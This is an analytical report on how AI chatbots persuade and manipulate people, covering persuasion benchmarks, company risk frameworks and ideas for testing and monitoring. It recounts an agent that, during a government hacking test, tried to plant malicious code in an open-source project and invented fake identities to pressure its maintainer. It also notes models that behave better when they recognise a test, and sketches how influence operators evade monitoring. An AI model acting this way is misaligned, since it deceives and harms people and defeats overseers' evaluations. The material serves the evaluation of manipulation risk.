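A chatbot can make a planted claim more credible than it would be on the site that published it. In the earlier rent example, a weak source raised a reader's belief from 40% to only about 45%, while a trusted one raised it to 73%. If a chatbot repeats the claim and the reader trusts the chatbot, the reader's belief rises to 73%, even though the evidence came from the weak source.

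A reader who knows that chatbots sometimes repeat false claims should still give their answers considerable weight. Suppose a chatbot affirms 90% of true claims and 25% of false ones. It is then 3.6 times as likely to affirm a true claim as a false one, so its affirmation would raise a reader's belief in a claim from about 40% to 71%. Following the links is a sensible precaution because they don't always support the answer. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis that found about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the cited sources.

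No published study seems to have traced a planted claim from a website, through a chatbot's answer, to a change in a voter's opinion. The evidence that repetition can override a model's preference for reliable sources comes from the laboratory, and NPR's test shows that some state-backed falsehoods get into real answers. The evidence on whether a chatbot's answers change opinions comes mostly from conversations lasting several minutes, with chatbots that researchers had told to persuade. A short answer about a judicial candidate contains fewer arguments than those conversations, but the voter has asked for it and may be about to fill in the ballot.

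## What should tests of AI manipulation measure?

Universities and government institutes ran most of the persuasion experiments described so far. The companies that build the models also test them before release, but they disagree about whether these tests can measure manipulation.

### How companies and regulators treat manipulation

Until April 2025, OpenAI rated how persuasive each new model was. It dropped this rating after its recent models had reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives priority to dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A gradual shift in public opinion, however large, fits the last criterion poorly. OpenAI decided to handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using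 its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this argument "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be moving away from treating persuasion as a core risk.

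Regulation has since brought manipulation back into the company's documents. The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) guides developers of general-purpose AI on complying with the AI Act, although following it does not conclusively prove compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) explains that companies that sign the code agree to set clear, measurable thresholds for how much of each systemic risk they will accept. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists harmful manipulation as one of four main categories of risk in its example framework for companies.

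OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the code and a California law, covers manipulation too, including influence operations and election interference. It sets three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and for loss of control over a model, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than testing beforehand.

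Google sets a threshold for manipulation, which it calls exploratory, in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and is reasonably likely to thereby add to severe harm. Google recommends protecting such a model from theft about as well as one that could greatly assist cyberattacks, but no better, because manipulation does harm more slowly and society has ways to defend itself.

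Anthropic has the most specific thresholds of the three. According to its summary of its commitments, it assesses manipulation under the framework it wrote to comply with regulations, while the thresholds in its voluntary safety policy cover other dangers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes two tiers. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and to build relationships, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

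Anthropic's percentages measure how much of the work a model can automate, not how much it changes opinion. None of the three companies specifies how far opinion would have to move, in how many people or for how long, for a model to cross the threshold. Without such figures, it is hard to see how a company could show whether a model had crossed it.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped produce, concluded that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments. That conclusion was cautious even in February 2026, and AI has since beaten champion debaters. The report also says that governments may adopt ineffective rules if they act early, and may leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive data.

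### Which models persuade most in one conversation?

A company could start by comparing its model with others on the same task. Chen and colleagues' 2026 benchmark compared seven models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released in 2025. In the first of two experiments, 12,988 Americans either talked to a chatbot or joined a comparison group. The chatbots argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition, or against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour.

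Everyone answered the policy question immediately afterwards. On tuition, the chatbots raised the share of people on their side by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of under a minute. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised it by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for the video. The video estimate comes from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the two samples, because a technical fault replaced the minimum-wage video with a blank page in this one.

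The chatbots were more persuasive than the adverts on both issues, but they had more time. In a typical conversation, the chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns. The comparison shows which format is more persuasive, but not whether a chatbot would be more persuasive than a campaigner given the same amount of time.

The second experiment, with 6,157 people, used newer models and had each chatbot argue against the participant's own view. The researchers randomly gave the chatbots either a plain instruction to persuade or the instruction that had worked best in the earlier British experiments, which was to use facts and evidence. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

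| Model | Plain instruction | Facts and evidence | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least in both experiments, but the ranking depends on the instructions. GPT-5 was about as persuasive as Claude Sonnet 4.5 when each was given the instruction that worked better for it. The estimates in the table have standard errors of two to five points, but GPT-4.1 also did worse with the information instruction in the first experiment, where the estimates were more precise. A manipulator would try several instructions and keep the best one, so a safety test should report a model's highest score as well as its average.

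Chen and colleagues also used the benchmark to examine whether facts make conversations more persuasive. They had one AI model suggest persuasive strategies from the conversations and another rate 4,790 conversations for ten of them. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were not noticeably more persuasive. Shifts were much larger in conversations that urged people to do something, such as phone a representative. But chatbots may make such suggestions to people who are already changing their minds, and the researchers warn against treating the association as causal.

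The models were also more persuasive when they argued for the liberal side. Each chatbot had to oppose the participant's view, so the researchers could not assign sides at random. The models may argue the liberal case better, or the conservatives in the sample may have been easier to persuade. A company that tested only one side of one issue could badly misjudge its model.

### What one conversation leaves out

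A benchmark like this holds almost everything constant except the model. That makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out most of what determines a real campaign's effect.

| | In the benchmark | In a fuller test |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Participants recruited through a paid survey site | Share of people who answer an unpaid message |
| Apparent source | A chatbot in a survey | The same text from a stranger and from someone the reader knows |
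| Repeated contact | One conversation | Several contacts over weeks, with regular questions about trust |
| Action | Opinion questions | A real petition, donation or voting record |
| Persistence | Opinion straight afterwards | Opinion a month later, and again after several months |

Any of these could change which model looks most dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion about 1.6 times as far as Grok 4. If Grok's messages drew 1.6 times as many replies, the two models would have about the same total effect. A gap that large is quite possible because so few people answer political messages. A model that writes friendlier opening lines could then help a campaign more than one that argues better. The petition experiments also suggested that the model that changes the most opinions may not produce the most action.

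A company doesn't need to measure all five for every release. It could run the short benchmark each time and save the longer tests for models that score well above their predecessors. The short benchmark would still miss a model that had become better at building trust but not at arguing.

### Can a model manipulate, and will it?

A model's capability to manipulate is what it can do when someone prompts it to try, and its propensity is what it actually does, whether or not anyone asks. Google DeepMind (2026) measures both, comparing people who talk to an explicitly steered model, people who talk to a less explicitly steered one, and people who see no AI. The difference between the two AI groups helps show how much of a model's manipulation depends on direct instructions.

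To measure capability, Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of its model, which has had less training to avoid harmful behaviour. The model runs a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media platforms, where it can create or acquire accounts, post, and track the results. The platforms ban some of its accounts and limit how often it can post, to see whether it adapts. In one scenario, the model tries to lower turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate, and in the other it tries to inflame divisions between social groups. These are the median scores out of 32 at the hardest level:

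| Model (helpful-only version) | Lowering turnout | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company classed the result as inconclusive for two reasons. First, the model scored so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between models near the threshold. Second, the targets were simulated users played by Claude, while Tier 2 depends partly on whether real people come to trust the model and keep their changed beliefs.

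Both reasons are sound, but they leave open what a company should do when its test is inconclusive. OpenAI says it has treated some models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, though its framework has no such threshold for manipulation. Anthropic did not conclude that Mythos 5.1 had crossed Tier 2. A company could announce in advance how it will treat an inconclusive result instead of deciding case by case.

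Anthropic's campaign test measures whether a model can run many accounts, but it has no human readers. The benchmark by Chen and colleagues measures whether a model can persuade people without using false identities. Neither test shows how many people a model would persuade through accounts it had invented.

Tests of propensity present the ordinary version of a model with requests it should refuse. Requests for political persuasion alone are a poor test because they are usually legitimate. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the chatbots agreed to argue their side in all but one conversation, in which Claude discussed both sides. A better test uses requests for deception. In a set of 300 election requests that broke Anthropic's rules, Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.67%, and it refused none of 300 legitimate ones.

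Longer conversations are harder for the models. Mythos 5.1 responded appropriately in 90% of them. In one, the user kept rewording a request for a list of supporters with invented identities, and the model kept refusing but explained how someone could make one. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, responded appropriately in 90% and 94% of simulated conversations about influence operations.

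A 90% success rate gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting harmful help, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Real attempts are not independent, and an inappropriate answer may not be useful to the person asking. But a test that starts afresh each time can't show what a persistent user would eventually get. Tests should measure that and report how many attempts it took.

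A model's propensity to manipulate also depends on who gives the instruction. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than the company's other recent models to follow a system prompt telling it to assert something false, if it judged the harm to be low. A business that wanted its chatbot to mislead customers about a local ballot measure might present the lie as harmless. Tests should therefore include instructions from the businesses that deploy a model as well as requests from its users.

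The clearest case of a model inventing identities without being asked came from a test of hacking skills. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing AI agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models when one tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, which is software that anyone may use and help improve. The agent then created fake online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, according to a statement from the institute quoted by Out-Law. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused it.

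The agent used the personas to create false support for its request, much as influence operations use fake accounts to make an opinion look popular. But it was trying to get code approved, so the case is weak evidence about political persuasion. The deception failed, which shows that a model can try to manipulate someone without being good at it.

*Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes the institute's finding of 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. Those figures don't show how often models act this way in ordinary use, because the institute had turned off their safety filters and given them hacking tasks. But a test that only asked models to create fake accounts and counted refusals would have missed this behaviour. To find it, testers need to give an agent a goal that a human is blocking and watch what it does.

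A good test result may still be misleading. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Tests may also underestimate a model's propensity to manipulate, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

### An experiment on trust and volume

None of these tests compares the effect of sending more messages with the effect of using a trusted messenger. A 2×2 experiment could do this by randomly assigning half the participants to receive AI-written messages from an unfamiliar source and half from a source they already trust. Within each half, some people, also chosen at random, would receive two messages over a month and others ten.

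Here is a set of invented results, in standard deviations of opinion change:

| | Two messages | Ten messages | Gain from eight more messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar source | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Trusted source | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gain from trust | 0.15 | 0.25 | |

The main effect of trust is 0.20, its average gain across the two message levels. The main effect of volume is 0.15. The interaction is 0.10, the difference between the gain from extra messages when the source is trusted (0.20) and when it is not (0.10). In this example, the gain from extra messages is twice as large for a trusted source, so an operator who could impersonate one would have more reason to send many messages.

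How many people the experiment needs depends on which of these figures the researchers want. Let N be the total number of people, divided equally among the four groups, and σ the standard deviation of opinion. Each group's average then has a variance of σ²/(N/4), or 4σ²/N. A main effect adds two averages, subtracts the other two and halves the result, while an interaction does not halve it. Their standard errors are therefore:

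main effect: ½ × √(4 × 4σ²/N) = 2σ/√N

interaction: √(4 × 4σ²/N) = 4σ/√N

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For that, the true effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error. Solving for N gives:

| Effect to detect | Calculation | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of 0.2σ | (2.8 × 2 / 0.2)² | 784 |
| Main effect of 0.15σ | (2.8 × 2 / 0.15)² | about 1,400 |
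| Interaction of 0.1σ | (2.8 × 4 / 0.1)² | about 12,500 |

An experiment with 784 people would probably detect the benefit of trust in this example, but it would have only about an 11% chance of detecting the interaction between trust and volume. The 95% margin of error for the interaction would be ±0.28, so a report that the two "did not interact" would be very weak evidence that there was no interaction.

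A test outside a paid survey would need a larger sample, because some people may never open the message. If half the people in every group didn't open it, all the differences would shrink by half and the sample would have to be four times as large, or about 50,000 people to test for the interaction. Researchers can reduce that number by asking for people's opinions beforehand and adjusting for them. If the earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8, this would cut the required sample by 64%, to about 18,000.

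The researchers would also have to vary only trust and volume. Ten messages normally contain more facts than two, so the two messages should be longer and cover the same facts as the ten. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a difference came from the number of messages or the amount of information. They would also need many trusted sources, because a test with three popular creators might only show how persuasive those three people are.

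People might also open more messages from a trusted source. Recording which messages each person opened would show how much of the trusted source's advantage could come from attention. To test whether trust also makes the words more convincing, the researchers could pay a separate sample to read every message. A fifth group would receive no messages and serve as the control.

### Limits on deceiving people

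The most realistic test of impersonation would deceive people about who is writing to them, as the undisclosed Reddit experiment did, and would have the same ethical problems. The trust experiment can avoid most of these problems by using real creators or community figures who agree to send AI-written messages under their own names. Participants can agree in advance to receive political messages without learning which ones are part of the experiment.

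People who expect persuasion may resist it more, as in the experiments with warnings, and this would lower the measured effects. The comparison between groups should be less affected, because everyone has had the same warning.

Google DeepMind's procedure ends with a debriefing, in which researchers explain the experiment to the participants. Debriefing them on the first day prevents researchers from measuring how long the effect would have lasted, but if researchers wait a month, participants may act on what they heard. A delay is easier to defend when the messages are accurate, because participants at least won't spend the month believing something false. Researchers can also avoid issues that people are about to vote on, and ask for participants' opinions again after the debriefing to check for lasting effects.

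Some tests, such as realistic attempts to stop people voting, can't ethically use human targets, so Anthropic's simulated users are a sensible substitute. But researchers still need evidence that simulated users react like real people. They could show harmless messages from the simulation to paid volunteers and compare their reactions with those of the simulated users. If the simulated users were much easier to persuade, the high scores would be less worrying.

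The incident in Britain shows that a test can also affect people who never agreed to take part. The maintainer did not know that the fake identities belonged to a government experiment. Agents that might deceive someone should therefore run in a closed copy of the internet, or at least be unable to create accounts or contact strangers on the real one.

### Checking models after release

OpenAI has a good reason to prefer monitoring after release. Influence operations depend on accounts, audiences and repeated attempts, which a company can see much more of once people are using the model. But monitoring begins only after the model is available, and it rarely shows whether anybody changed their mind. It is also hard for a company to judge how much monitoring it needs if it has never measured how persuasive its model is.

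An output audit gives a model a fixed set of questions and checks the answers for slant, falsehood or deception. Anthropic's audit for political bias uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing viewpoints, on 150 topics. A Claude model judges whether the two answers in each pair are comparable in depth and quality. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Part of the gain came from treating opposing viewpoints more equally when asked to convince the user of a position.

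That audit measures fairness, not safety against manipulation, so a model that wrote equally good propaganda for both sides would score well. An audit for manipulation could count how often a model's messages contain a claim to be human, an invented personal experience or a citation to a source that doesn't exist.

If an auditor asks 300 questions and finds no deceptive answers, the true rate of deception could still be as high as about 1%, because a model with that rate would give no deceptive answers to 300 questions about 5% of the time. If users asked a million similar questions, a 1% rate would produce about 10,000 deceptive answers. Audits of rare behaviour therefore need thousands of questions.

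Usage data can show how many people a chatbot reaches, which laboratory tests do not measure. For this, companies would have to count people as well as conversations, and publish how many users ask for political advice, how often they come back and how many ask about the same contest. They could do this without releasing what anyone wrote. With an audit of the chatbot's answers, these figures would give a rough idea of how many voters a slanted chatbot could reach.

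Account-level monitoring looks for patterns across everything one customer does. A request for a short biography of a retired nurse in Ohio is harmless on its own, and a test of single requests shouldn't flag it. But three hundred such biographies in a week, followed by posts in each person's voice about the same candidate, look like a network of false personas. Google lists account moderation and user verification among the safeguards it may use for models that reach its thresholds.

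Detection is difficult because few accounts belong to manipulators. Suppose 100 out of a million accounts run false personas, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. It would flag 90 manipulators and about 1,000 innocent customers, including novelists and game designers who invent characters. Only about 8% of the flagged accounts would be manipulators, so a person would have to review each case before the company banned anyone.

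An operator can also spread the work across several companies' models, so that no company sees the whole pattern, or run an open model that no company monitors. Social media platforms are then better placed to catch the personas, because they can see which accounts post together even when they can't tell which model wrote the posts.
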